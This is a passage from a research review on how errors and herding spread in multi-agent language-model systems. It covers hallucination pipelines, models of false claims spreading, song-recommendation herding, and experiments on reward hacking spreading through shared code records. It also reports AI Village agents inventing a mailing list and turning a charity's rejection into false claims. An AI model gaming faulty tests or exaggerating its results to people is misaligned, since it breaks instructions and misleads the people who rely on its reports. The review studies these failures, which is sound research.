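| Precision of the detector tested | 92% | 35% |
| Score before deleting flagged messages | 40.0 | 74.2 |
| Score after deleting flagged messages | 46.0 | 73.0 |

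The detector, Gemini 2.5 Pro, saw both the message and the receiver's evidence. It did well enough on BIRD but far too poorly on 2WikiMultihopQA. The break-even figure for 2WikiMultihopQA is rough because it rests on only 16 wrong messages. Still, a reliable sender generally makes detection harder, because when few messages are wrong, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most flagged messages are correct.

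### Unused evidence in failed runs

Gong and colleagues studied a single handoff with short answers and evidence chosen to be sufficient. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems on longer tasks. They had Anthropic's Claude read each run and record where the first error entered and whether anything later contradicted it. Half of these first errors entered within the first 18% of the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it.

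These figures don't give the rate at which agents ignore contrary evidence, because the sample contains only failures. Runs in which an agent noticed the evidence and fixed the mistake may have succeeded, which would have excluded them from the sample. The study also doesn't show that agents failed to use the evidence because of another agent's answer. Gong's experiment included a hidden-message condition to test for that effect.

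### Errors that later agents cannot check

An agent can also pass on a mistake because it lacks the evidence to catch it. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, studied how these inherited errors change over four steps. A Researcher agent extracts figures from company filings, an Analyst computes changes and ratios, a Writer turns them into a report, and a Reviewer checks the report for consistency. Only the Researcher sees the filings. Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong numbers in the Researcher's output, across 140 questions.

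In their illustration, the Researcher reports Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The Analyst uses that figure to calculate an 8.3% increase, the Writer attributes the increase to supply chain disruption, and the Reviewer approves the report as soundly reasoned. The report then contains a growth rate and an explanation that are both consistent with the wrong figure.

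Economists would not call this a cascade, because the later agents have no private signals to disregard. Giving the Analyst the filing could fix an inherited error, but it would not help an agent that already has the filing and overrides it. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) describes a different kind of chain, in which each agent receives the original prompt and all earlier outputs. If the prompt contains the evidence, later agents in that chain can check a claim against it, but they could still inherit an error or override the evidence.

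Errors became harder to spot as they moved along the pipeline. GPT-4o, judging only by plausibility, flagged 72.0% of them in the Researcher's output and 50.9% in the final report. A program that compared the numbers with reference values flagged 91.9% at the start and 67.1% at the end.

Singh and Pawar then compared three versions of the pipeline. Without checks, 60.7% of the planted errors survived into the final report. With a check after the last agent, 58.4% survived, and with a check after each agent, 16.2% did. They conclude that a check at the end fails because by then the original claim is no longer in a form that anyone can verify.

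Much of the difference probably has a simpler explanation, which is that no agent came after the final check to correct the errors it flagged. The earlier checks passed a correction to the next agent. The number-matching program still found two thirds of the errors in final reports, so sending those reports back for revision might have removed many of those errors. The experiment therefore shows that checks are useful when someone can act on them, but it is weaker evidence about how much their timing matters.

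The paper also reports that 89.3% of errors escape the third check, and treats this as a sign that they have become almost irreversible. But this percentage appears to count all 346 planted errors, including those that earlier checks had already removed. Only 24.6% were still present when the third check ran, and it flagged 10.7%. If all the flagged errors were among those still present, the third check caught more than two fifths of the remaining errors.

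### A model of how an error spreads

In a shared log, an agent may meet the same error in several entries and over several rounds. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this in the way that epidemiologists model infection. Let s_i(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted a particular false claim by round t, either by stating it or by relying on it. In the next round this becomes

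s_i(t+1) = (1−δ) s_i(t) + (1−s_i(t)) f_i(t).

The recovery rate δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round, for whatever reason. The term f_i(t) is the chance that an agent without the claim picks it up from the agents whose output it reads. Each of those that holds the claim has a separate chance β of passing it on, so

f_i(t) = 1 − ∏ (1 − β s_j(t)),

where the product runs over the agents that agent i reads.

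Xie and colleagues fitted the model to groups with four communication structures. The fitted β ranged from 0.37 to 0.92, and the recovery rate δ from 0 to 0.025. At the highest recovery rate, an agent that never encountered the claim again would still have an even chance of holding it after 27 rounds.

The group with that recovery rate was decentralised and had a β of 0.37. Suppose that four agents in such a group all read one another and one starts with the error. The average probability that an agent holds the error rises from 25% to 52% after one round, 76% after two and 89% after three, and levels off at about 97%. An agent that reads the claim from one other agent has a 37% chance of adopting it, while one that reads it from three has a 75% chance. The model double counts copied claims because its formula treats the three as separate attempts to persuade even if two of them copied the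 first.

Xie and colleagues define lock-in as when the average probability of holding the false claim stays above a chosen threshold for a set number of rounds. This definition is broader than the cascade model's, which depends on unused private signals. Their model has no private signals, and a true claim would spread by the same equation. A recovery rate δ near zero could therefore mean that agents ignored evidence against the claim or that they had none. One could distinguish these cases by giving some agents a document that contradicts the claim and checking whether δ rises.

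## Song recommendations in parallel groups of agents

If nearly every agent in a log ends up favouring cause A, the first few entries may have swayed the rest, or A may have had the best support. We can't tell which from a single run. But if we restart the same group several times and it settles on A in some runs and B in others, chance events during the runs must have decided the outcome. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to language models, using long sequences of agents that recommended songs.

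### The Music Lab

The method comes from a study of people, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006). On a website called the Music Lab, 14,341 visitors could play 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. In each of two experiments, the site randomly assigned visitors to nine groups. People in eight of the groups, which had about 700 members each, saw how often earlier members of their own group had downloaded each song. The ninth group had about 1,400 members, who saw no counts. The first experiment showed the songs in random order, and the second listed them with the most downloaded at the top.

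All counts started at zero and the groups differed only by chance, yet they ended up with different hits. The differences were larger when the site sorted the list by popularity. Songs that did best in the group without counts rarely did badly elsewhere, and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could have almost any result. Salganik and colleagues called this "reminiscent of (but not identical to)" an information cascade.

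### The version for agents

Hashemi and colleagues generated 48 new songs with the AI music tool Suno, which reduced the risk that a model already knew how popular a song was. The agents got only titles and lyrics. Each agent's prompt gave it an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. The agent then took two steps:

1. It read all 48 titles and picked four songs.
2. It read the lyrics of those four and answered yes or no to whether it would recommend each one to others.

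Each yes raised that song's count by one before the next agent's turn. Each of 13 models was tested in three conditions. One independent group of 1,440 agents never saw the counts. Eight groups of 720 agents each saw the counts beside titles in random order, which the paper calls weak influence. Another eight groups of the same size saw the titles sorted by count, which it calls strong influence. Agents in these sixteen groups saw the counts in both steps but never saw anyone's reasons. Five of the models were reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other eight ranged from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the very small Gemma 3 4B.

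### Measuring divergence, unpredictability and self-correction

A song's market share is the fraction of a group's recommendations that go to it. Its share in the independent group measures its appeal to that model.

Divergence measures how much an influenced group's song shares differ from the independent group's. If a song has share p in the influenced group and q in the independent group, it contributes p × log(p/q), and the divergence is the sum over all songs. With natural logarithms, a song with a 2% share in the independent group and 20% in the influenced group adds 0.20 × 2.3, or 0.46. If the two groups have identical shares, the divergence is zero.

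Unpredictability measures how much the influenced groups differ from one another. Suppose there are three songs and two groups. The first group gives 60% of its recommendations to song X, 30% to Y and 10% to Z, and the second gives them 20%, 30% and 50%. The differences are 40, 0 and 40 percentage points, so the unpredictability is their average, 26.7 points or 0.267. With eight groups, it is the average over all 28 pairs. Multiplying the unpredictability by half the number of songs gives the fraction of its recommendations that one group would have to move to other songs to match the other group, which in this example is 0.267 × 1.5, or 40%.

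If the counts drew every group to the same unappealing song, divergence would be high but unpredictability would be zero, so high unpredictability, rather than high divergence, is the sign that small early differences mattered.

To test for self-correction, Hashemi and colleagues used a procedure that van de Rijt had applied to the Music Lab in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019). They split each group's recommendations into an earlier and a later half, and measured how closely each half's song ranking matched the independent group's. A closer match in the later half indicates self-correction.

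### How far the groups drifted

Average divergence among the models was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and about four times under strong influence, where the list was sorted. The ratio fell because sorting affected people more than it affected the models. Non-reasoning models diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. Under strong influence, GPT-5 was close to the human figure, while Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as people.

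The ninefold gap may exaggerate the difference in how readily models and people follow others. Even without seeing counts, the models concentrated their recommendations on fewer songs than people did, so more songs probably had tiny baseline shares. A song that rises to 10% adds twice as much divergence if it started at 0.1% as if it started at 1%.

Unpredictability doesn't depend on the baseline in this way, and the gap is smaller. With a sorted list, two groups of the same non-reasoning model would have had to move 70% of their recommendations, on average, to match each other. The figure was about 37% for reasoning models. For people it was about 30%, based on the Music Lab values in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012). Without counts, it was about 7% for the models and 10% for people. Three reasoning models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet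 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, were slightly more predictable than people when the list was sorted, but all 13 models were less predictable than people when it wasn't.

Randomness in the models' answers doesn't seem to cause the divergence. When Hashemi and colleagues reduced it for the eight non-reasoning models, divergence under strong influence rose slightly, from 1.62 to 1.75. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning before each answer mentioned the songs' popularity in every record.

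### What the first 30 agents predicted

To measure dependence on early choices directly, Hashemi and colleagues compared two predictors of a song's popularity in an influenced group. They correlated the song's share among the group's first 30 agents with its share among all later agents, and its appeal with its share in the whole group. A correlation of 1 is a perfect linear match.

| Population | Appeal, weak influence | First 30, weak influence | Appeal, strong influence | First 30, strong influence |
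|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.740 | 0.316 | 0.557 | 0.723 |
| Reasoning models, average | 0.738 | 0.878 | 0.689 | 0.882 |
| Non-reasoning models, average | 0.487 | 0.866 | 0.336 | 0.932 |
| GPT-5 | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.741 | 0.947 | 0.779 | 0.858 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.305 | 0.792 | 0.118 | 0.998 |

The first 30 agents' recommendations predicted the later shares better than appeal did for 12 of the 13 models under weak influence and for all 13 under strong influence. In the sorted groups of Gemma 3 4B, these early recommendations predicted the later shares almost perfectly, while appeal predicted very little.

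Agents built on the same model have similar tastes, so early and late choices would resemble each other even if no agent saw any counts. A high correlation with the first 30 agents is therefore not enough to show that later agents followed them. The gap between the two predictors is more informative, and under strong influence it averaged 0.60 for non-reasoning models but only 0.19 for reasoning models. The human figures for the first 30 are also noisier, because 30 visitors to the Music Lab made only about 40 downloads, spread over 48 songs, whereas 30 agents could make up to 120 recommendations. Most of the first 30 agents had themselves seen counts, so we can't tell from this result how few agents it takes to shape the group's later choices.

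More capable models were less susceptible. Hashemi and colleagues compared divergence with each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, science and other skills. The rank correlation was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the latter narrowly missed statistical significance. The reasoning models also scored higher on average, 32 against 11, and 13 models are too few to separate the effect of reasoning from that of general ability. GPT-5 nano, a reasoning model with a score of 19, diverged more under strong influence than some non-reasoning models, which suggests that reasoning alone isn't enough to make a model resistant.

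Models stronger than these are now in use, and if the trend holds, they should follow song counts less. But when a log contains only conclusions, as in the slow market, better reasoning could lead to more copying.

### Why people's choices recovered

In the Music Lab, later downloads matched the songs' appeal better than earlier ones did in 15 of the 16 influenced groups. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 when the order was random and from 0.58 to 0.66 when the list was sorted. To see how much further it could have risen, van de Rijt drew samples of the same size from the group that saw no counts. In the later half, these samples correlated with the full ranking at 0.79 for the random-order comparison and 0.75 for the sorted one, so the random-order groups had almost fully recovered and the sorted groups had only partly recovered.

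The models showed no such pattern. Some groups moved towards the independent ranking and others moved away, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. Hashemi and colleagues call lasting departures from the independent ranking "runaway cascades", though they note that longer sequences might still have corrected themselves. A change near zero also means different things for different models. GPT-5's groups had little to correct because they stayed fairly close to its independent choices throughout, while Gemma 3 4B's sorted groups remained far from its independent choices.

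Krumme and colleagues offer an explanation of why people recovered. Download counts influenced which songs visitors played, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. A mediocre song with an early lead therefore got many plays but few downloads per play, and better songs gradually caught up. In the urn experiment, the correction came from noisy guesses instead. The mechanism Krumme and colleagues describe would fail if the counts also swayed the agents' judgement in the second step, when they saw the counts again while reading the lyrics. Hashemi and colleagues don't report the two steps separately, so it isn't clear whether the counts changed what the agents thought of the lyrics or only which lyrics they read. Hiding the counts in the second step would settle this.

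Van de Rijt also worked out how strong social influence has to be to keep a worse option in the lead. A majority for that option must produce a majority at least as large among the people who choose next. Suppose that only 15% of people would choose A over B on their own, but by chance 95% of the first group pick A. If a second group of the same size are swayed halfway from their own preference towards the crowd, 55% of them choose A, which brings A's overall share down to 75%. Of the people who then see that figure, only 45% choose A. A's share keeps falling until B takes the lead.

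In van de Rijt's own experiment, people answered seven two-way questions, such as which of two pictures they preferred, after seeing false counts in which the less popular option had 93% of earlier choices. That option lost its lead on all seven questions. In *Leading the Herd astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts inverted the download counts of the Music Lab songs partway through the experiment, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. Van de Rijt paired each song with the one whose count it had received and found that wherever the swap had favoured the worse song, its lead was shrinking when the experiment ended.

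Lock-in is possible without such extreme influence if people react merely to one option being ahead. In *The marginal majority effect*, Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2024) define lock-in as any lasting majority for the less appealing option, whether or not anyone has ignored private evidence. They proved that this can happen whenever the jump in an option's chances as it takes the lead is larger than the gap in appeal between the options. For example, suppose 45% of people choose A over B when the options are tied, 35% when B is barely ahead and 55% when A is barely ahead. The 20-point jump is larger than the 10-point gap in appeal between A (45%) and B (55%), so a bare majority for A can sustain itself. The condition correctly predicted most cases of lock-in in three earlier sets of experiments with people. A log that opens with a summary such as "most agents favour cause A" could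 have a similar effect, because the summary is the same whether the majority is 51% or 95%.

### From songs to findings

The comparison with people is the weakest part of the study, as Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge. The agents read lyrics instead of listening to music, had to pick four songs instead of playing as many as they wanted, and recommended songs to others instead of downloading them for themselves. Other listeners' choices are better evidence of what others will like than of one's own taste, so the agents had more reason to follow the counts. These differences matter little for a shared log, because the comparison between influenced and independent groups of the same model doesn't involve people.

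Each group used only one model, as many real teams of agents do. A mixed group might correct itself more easily if some of its models paid little attention to the counts and so kept adding independent judgements, like the independent minority in Bohren's theory.

The lack of a right answer matters more. The independent group's choices are only a rough guide to which songs are good, because agents picked songs by title before reading any lyrics. Among people, Krumme and colleagues found almost no relation between how often a title attracted a play and how often a play led to a download. Counts could therefore help a group find good songs with dull titles, and this would be measured as divergence from the independent group. In a log of findings, "cause A" is either right or wrong, and a decisive test can expose a mistake in a way that reading lyrics cannot.

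Groups don't always correct early mistakes, though, even when a question has a right answer. *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (European University Institute, 2020) describes an experiment by Frey and van de Rijt in which up to 100 people took turns answering questions with two options. They eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions, but when the first few people got a difficult question wrong, the majority stayed wrong to the end.

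The agents also had no controlled private signals. Their assigned tastes differed, but a fondness for jazz isn't evidence that a song is good, and the experiment didn't test whether an agent shown the same counts but given a different signal would change its choice. The experiment therefore shows herding that depends on early choices, but it can't show an information cascade in the economists' sense. An agent that has just run a diagnostic test has its own evidence to weigh against the log, so it might follow the log less than these agents followed the counts.

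Because the counts help decide which songs agents read, the experiment is less like the basic cascade model and more like some real logs. A song that no agent picks to read can't earn a recommendation, however good its lyrics are. Similarly, if early entries blame the configuration file, later agents may open that file and never examine the database connection, so they don't find the evidence for cause B. In an extra condition of van de Rijt's experiment, people could choose only from the options that two randomly selected predecessors had chosen. The worse option then kept its lead in two of the seven cases. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents read 12 songs instead of four, average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75. But the groups still differed nearly as much from one another. They would have had to move 48% of their recommendations to match, compared with 57%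 when agents read four songs.

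## Coding teams that share a record of submissions

Agents that write software together can usually read one another's work, whereas the song recommenders saw only how often earlier agents had chosen each title. Later agents may therefore copy the method in a bad entry as well as its conclusion. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this with 20,111 agents, many of which could open a file of their teammates' earlier submissions.

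Each agent received a programming problem and a set of visible tests. One test expected a wrong value, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to work around the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. Agents could stay within the rules by handing in a correct program even though it failed that test, or by pointing out that the test was wrong. Code written to pass the faulty test counted as a violation.

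After each round, a program copied every teammate's code into the shared record and marked it "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests or "rejected" if it hadn't. Correct code couldn't pass those tests, so an accepted entry was almost always a violation.

Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which committed violations 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams with a live record, 33% of agents committed violations in the first round, while the record was still empty. In later rounds, 94% of agents that saw an accepted violation committed one themselves, compared with 4% of those whose record held only honest work. This gap may exaggerate the record's influence, because a problem that led one agent to commit a violation in the first round would probably lead its teammates to do the same in the second. Vaid avoided this difficulty in later experiments by choosing what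 the record contained.

### The first accepted violation

In one of these experiments, the record showed between zero and three accepted violations. Each figure in the table is the share of 78 agents that committed a violation.

| Model | None in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first entry had by far the largest effect. It multiplied the odds of a violation by about 7 for Terra, 30 for Luna and 60 for GPT-4.1. For GPT-4.1, the next two entries together multiplied the odds by only 2.5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 didn't follow the record. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted violation.

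An information cascade should look different, because agents with equally accurate signals normally start copying when one option leads by two. A jump at the first entry could still occur if agents always copied when that entry contradicted their own signal, but the agents in this experiment had no conflicting signals. They all had the same instructions, and any of them could run the tests and find that correct code failed. A teammate's submission therefore wasn't a sign of private evidence that the reader lacked.

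### Permission or a usable method

Vaid considers two other explanations. The agent may treat the "accepted" label as permission, because it shows that the system tolerates the violation. Or the entry may give the agent working code for a test that it couldn't otherwise pass.

Several experiments with Luna help to separate the two. Some removed the labels, and others removed a sentence in the instructions that said the system accepts code that passes the visible tests.

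| What the agent saw | Acceptance sentence | Agents that committed a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Empty record | No | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Empty record | Yes | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| Violation without a label | No | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| Violation without a label | Yes | 74 of 84 (88%) |
| Violation labelled "accepted" | No | 68 of 84 (81%) |
| Violation labelled "accepted" | Yes | 81 of 84 (96%) |

These figures come from three experiments, and the 68 agents in the second row worked alone while the others worked in teams, so small differences mean little. The larger differences suggest that both explanations are partly right. The acceptance sentence raised violations from 6% to 44% even though it didn't show agents how to commit one, and a teammate's code raised them to 64% with no sign that anyone had accepted the code.

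The sentence may have influenced agents by telling them how the system would grade their work, rather than by giving permission in the ordinary sense. An agent trying to get a good grade could act on that information without treating the rule as lifted. Vaid's evidence for permission includes the agents' written reasoning, which often cited the earlier acceptance. Vaid also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on the small open model Llama-3.1-8B to detect whether the model had been told that violations were allowed. On a scale where 0 was the reading for an agent working alone and 1 the reading after explicit permission, an accepted violation scored 0.49 and the same violation without labels scored 0.35, with overlapping uncertainty ranges.

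Other results are hard to explain by permission alone. Agents copied violations written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but those written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. The style of the code shouldn't have made such a difference if only acceptance mattered. When Vaid showed lone agents a working violation as an anonymous snippet, the number that committed one rose from 4 to 12 of 60, and attributing the snippet to an accepted teammate didn't raise it further. Seeing a method with no author therefore had some effect, but a much smaller one than seeing an entry in a team record.

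Agents may also have learned from their teammates' failures. When the record showed six honest teammates whose correct code had failed, 14% of agents committed violations, compared with none when the record was empty. None of the entries showed how to commit a violation or included an accepted submission.

A third possibility, closer to the economists' theory, is that agents that see accepted code conclude that the test is right and that they have misread the problem. When Vaid added a note to the record saying that the test was known to be faulty, violations fell from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1 and from 61% to 32% for Terra, but only from 95% to 81% for Luna. Some agents may have been following the record because they were unsure of the facts. But the note may also have reminded them of the rule, and many still committed violations after reading it.

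An experiment could separate the effect of seeing the method from the effect of a teammate's example by telling agents that a teammate's violation had been accepted, without showing them the code. If the code is what matters, violations should fall to roughly the level that the acceptance sentence produces alone.

### Rejections, reversals and warnings

Vaid showed agents the same violation with different labels to test whether changing the label would stop them from copying it. Most agents copied it even when the record marked it "rejected", though fewer did than when it was marked "accepted". In another version, the record kept the original acceptance but added that an audit had reversed it and that the system had penalised the agent responsible. Copying fell from 96% to 68%, but it isn't clear whether agents were responding to the reversal or the penalty.

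In a further experiment, another Luna agent read the code and decided what to accept. It approved only one of 172 violations, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the violation in the record still committed one. Rejecting a submission changes its approval status but leaves the working code where every agent can read it. Vaid didn't test whether removing the entry would help. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-lasting agent memory, notes that a deletion has to reach every copy that other agents have derived from the original, and that research on shared memory rarely measures whether it does.

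Warnings worked well if they arrived before an acceptance. In one experiment, the record held the unlabelled work of six teammates, one of which had committed a violation. With no warning, 61 of 80 agents also committed one. That fell to 12 of 80 when one honest agent posted a message in the team chat naming the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 of 80 when there were two such messages. In a separate test, a message from the violator in favour of its approach made almost no difference, with 53 of 84 agents committing a violation after it and 54 without it.

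In a cascade, one new piece of public evidence can also undo a long run of copying. But these warnings contained little that agents couldn't find for themselves, since the rule was in their instructions and they could run the tests. The warnings probably worked by drawing attention to the rule, or by showing that a teammate took it seriously.

A warning was much less effective when the record labelled the violation "accepted". After the warning, 82% of agents still committed a violation, compared with 20% after the identical warning when the entry had no label. An honest agent's note above its own code in an accepted record had almost no effect: 78 of 84 agents committed violations with the note, compared with 81 without it. The most effective chat message accompanied a record without acceptance labels, so the difference between its effect and the note's may be due more to the label than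 to where the warning appeared.

The record also affected how agents handled a later problem. Agents solved two problems in a single conversation, the second with an empty record. Those that had seen an accepted violation in the first record committed one on the second problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so the notes passed on little of the tendency.

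### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far one violation could spread. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent committed a violation in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code.

On the first problem, 11% of the other agents committed violations in the round after the planted violation, and the share rose to 30% three rounds later. When the planted honest agents posted warnings, the share in that later round was 12%. Agents with at least one violating neighbour committed violations 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. In some networks an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of one another, while others had random links. The violation spread a little further in the random networks (34% of agents, compared with 26%). This would be expected if a single exposure is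 often enough for an agent to adopt the violation, because random links carry the code to distant parts of the network sooner. However, 12 networks are too few to confirm this.

On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents committed a violation, even though the networks again included a planted agent that did. The model and the network design were the same as before, so whether an early entry spreads at all can depend on the task. The two problems may have differed in how easily an agent could adapt the planted code, or in how obvious it was that the test was wrong.

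### Predicting spread from one agent's response

It may be possible to predict such spread without knowing why agents copy. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, measured how a single agent responds to its contacts and used the result to predict the behaviour of 1,000 agents. The agents decide whether to share a political post and have no private signals. The method requires no assumptions about what they believe.

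The researchers told a small open model, Mistral 7B, that m of the k accounts it followed supported a post, and asked whether it would share it. They repeated the question 200 times for each combination of m and k. The share of "yes" answers is the response, f(m, k). An agent that declines gets another chance whenever one more contact shares the post, so the probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have done so is

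F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k)).

Suppose an agent with three contacts has a 20% chance of sharing after the first contact shares, 40% after the second and 60% after the third. The probability that it declines all three times is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 19%, so it has an 81% chance of sharing. Baumann and Starnini put these probabilities into a standard model of spread on networks and calculated how many agents would eventually share.

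They then ran the networks with a live language model making every decision, and the results were close to the predictions. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post about gun ownership, the agent had an 82% chance of sharing it too, compared with at most 23% for the other three posts. In a network where agents had two contacts on average, the gun post's reach jumped to 73% of agents from a starting group of 1.6%. The reach of the other three posts grew gradually with the size of the starting group.

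The researchers' predictions failed when they assumed that the number of contacts an agent had did not affect its response. An agent almost never shared a post when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it, but when 20 of 100 had, which is the same fraction, it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. If agents respond to logs similarly, a measurement made with ten entries may not apply to a log of a hundred.

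Baumann and Starnini acknowledge that some features of their setup make the good fit less surprising. Their agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers, so the measured response described them completely. Describing agents with memories or access to one another's arguments would require many more measurements. The study also used only one model, one prompt and four posts.

In Vaid's networks, this approach would measure how often an agent commits a violation when none, one or more of its six neighbours have done so. The response to neighbours' violations would presumably be high on the first problem and close to zero on the second. Researchers could make this prediction without deciding whether agents treat a neighbour's violation as permission or learn the method from it.

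Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, derived a simpler condition of the same kind. In their setting, each agent reads k earlier submissions that passed the tests. Let θ be the chance that it commits a violation when exactly one of them contains one, and u its chance of passing honestly when none does. While violations are rare, their share among passing submissions is multiplied at each step by about

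R = kθ / u.

Violations become more common if R is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. When each agent reads five submissions and θ is 8%, R is 0.5 for agents that pass honestly 80% of the time and 2 for agents that do so 20% of the time. Honest successes lower R because they give later agents something else to copy.

Vaid's task was unusual because no correct program could pass, so u was effectively zero and no honest successes competed with the violations. Hu and colleagues also asked an agent to combine the work of four others, one of which had committed a violation. If an honest candidate had also passed, the final submission almost never contained the violation. Vaid's rates therefore probably describe the worst case, in which only entries that break the rules can pass.

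The two studies differ on which models copy most. Hu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied violations from one source in 52% to 85% of its submissions, while GPT-5.5 did so less than 1% of the time. In Vaid's experiments, the OpenAI models copied and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Hu and colleagues point out that a low rate isn't always a sign of good conduct, because a model may fail to copy a method it finds difficult. Difficulty can't explain the result for Opus 5.5, which identified and reported the faulty test every time.

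A response curve can't show whether a group is in an information cascade, because agents that read the log rationally also produce a response curve. In Baumann and Starnini's model, agents can't take back a decision to share, which rules out self-correction from the start, and no post is a right or wrong answer. But researchers could extend their method to a log of findings by measuring the response separately for agents with different private signals and checking whether the difference disappears as entries accumulate.

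### Errors that lasted for days

All of these experiments ended after a few rounds. There doesn't seem to be a published case of the same thing in ordinary work, where agents rely on one shared document for days or weeks and an observer can trace the first error. Errors are easier to trace in short runs. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the visible failure typically came five recorded steps after the first error.

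The closest match comes from the AI Village, a public project in which agents have their own computers, a group chat and private memory files. In May and June 2025, four of them were organising an event for 100 people. According to AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event*, OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list, although people repeatedly told them it had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its mailbox but found only the addresses of the agents and the help desk. The agents eventually gave up.

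AI Digest's project timeline, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, includes a message from an organiser correcting a similar belief about lost sign-ups. He thought one agent had made them up and "then you all recorded it to your memory".

At first the other agents inherited the error, since they had no evidence of their own about the list. Later, each failed search and each correction from a person gave them evidence against it, but for four days they carried on as before. This resembles lock-in followed by self-correction. It isn't a clean example of a cascade, because the agents talked to one another throughout and nobody recorded what each would have believed without the others. They also passed the error on through a chat and separate memories, not through one shared log.

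*What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich's outside account of the Village, describes how the agents' memory could preserve such a mistake. After 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file, and it summarises the file when it grows too long. The conclusion tends to survive the summaries, while the reasons and doubts are lost. In another incident, agents spent a day searching for a document that didn't exist, then took a human's correction as an attempt to deceive them. They relied on logs of their own searches and discussions, which were no evidence that the document existed.

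Kozobarich also traces an error through a longer campaign. The agents had built a website that checked people's eligibility for benefits, and they offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite rejection, which may have been automatic. The agents recorded the rejection in memory as "social proof" that the tool was useful and as something to mention in future messages. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that the charity's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

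Here both the original email and the false claim that grew out of it are known. But copying may not fully explain the claim. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that GPT-5 misused the rejection in the same way in only seven emails, while Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven truthful ones. An agent trying to win support has its own reason to exaggerate, regardless of what its memory file contains.

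In one long software project, the record had too little influence on the agent. *Memory as Infrastructure* (Helwig, 2026) describes eight months of work with Anthropic's Claude Code on a 633,000-line program, guided by written memories that carried over between sessions. In three consecutive early sessions, the agent proposed building a component that already existed, although it had the design documents in front of it each time. Kozobarich likewise found that agents in the Village wrote guides and histories that later agents never opened.

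Agents read short records. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), groups of four agents had a storage area but were not told it was shared. When an agent saw another agent's entry in a listing, it went on to read the entry in 98% of cases. An early error in a small log will therefore almost certainly reach the next agent, whereas in a large archive agents may miss both the error and any entry that corrects it.

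## Many entries that rest on one source

Agents that never copy one another can still agree on a mistake if they rely on the same file or run on the same model, so a reader of their log has to decide how much weight to give their agreement. Suppose ten agents investigate the web service without reading the log, and all ten write "cause A". If each relied on its own test with q = 2/3, the odds in favour of A are about 1,000 to 1. If all ten relied on one error report, their entries together are only slightly stronger evidence than a single entry.

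The effective number of independent reports measures this loss. If k reports are equally accurate, they are worth

k / [1 + (k−1)ρ]

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two reports. It is 0 if one report's error gives no information about another's, and 1 if the reports always err together. Ten reports with ρ = 0.5 are worth 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or 1.8. A hundred are worth 1.98, and no number of them can be worth more than 1/ρ, which is 2. For right-or-wrong entries, suppose that two agents are each wrong one time in three. With ρ = 0.5, if one of them is wrong, the other is also wrong two times in three.

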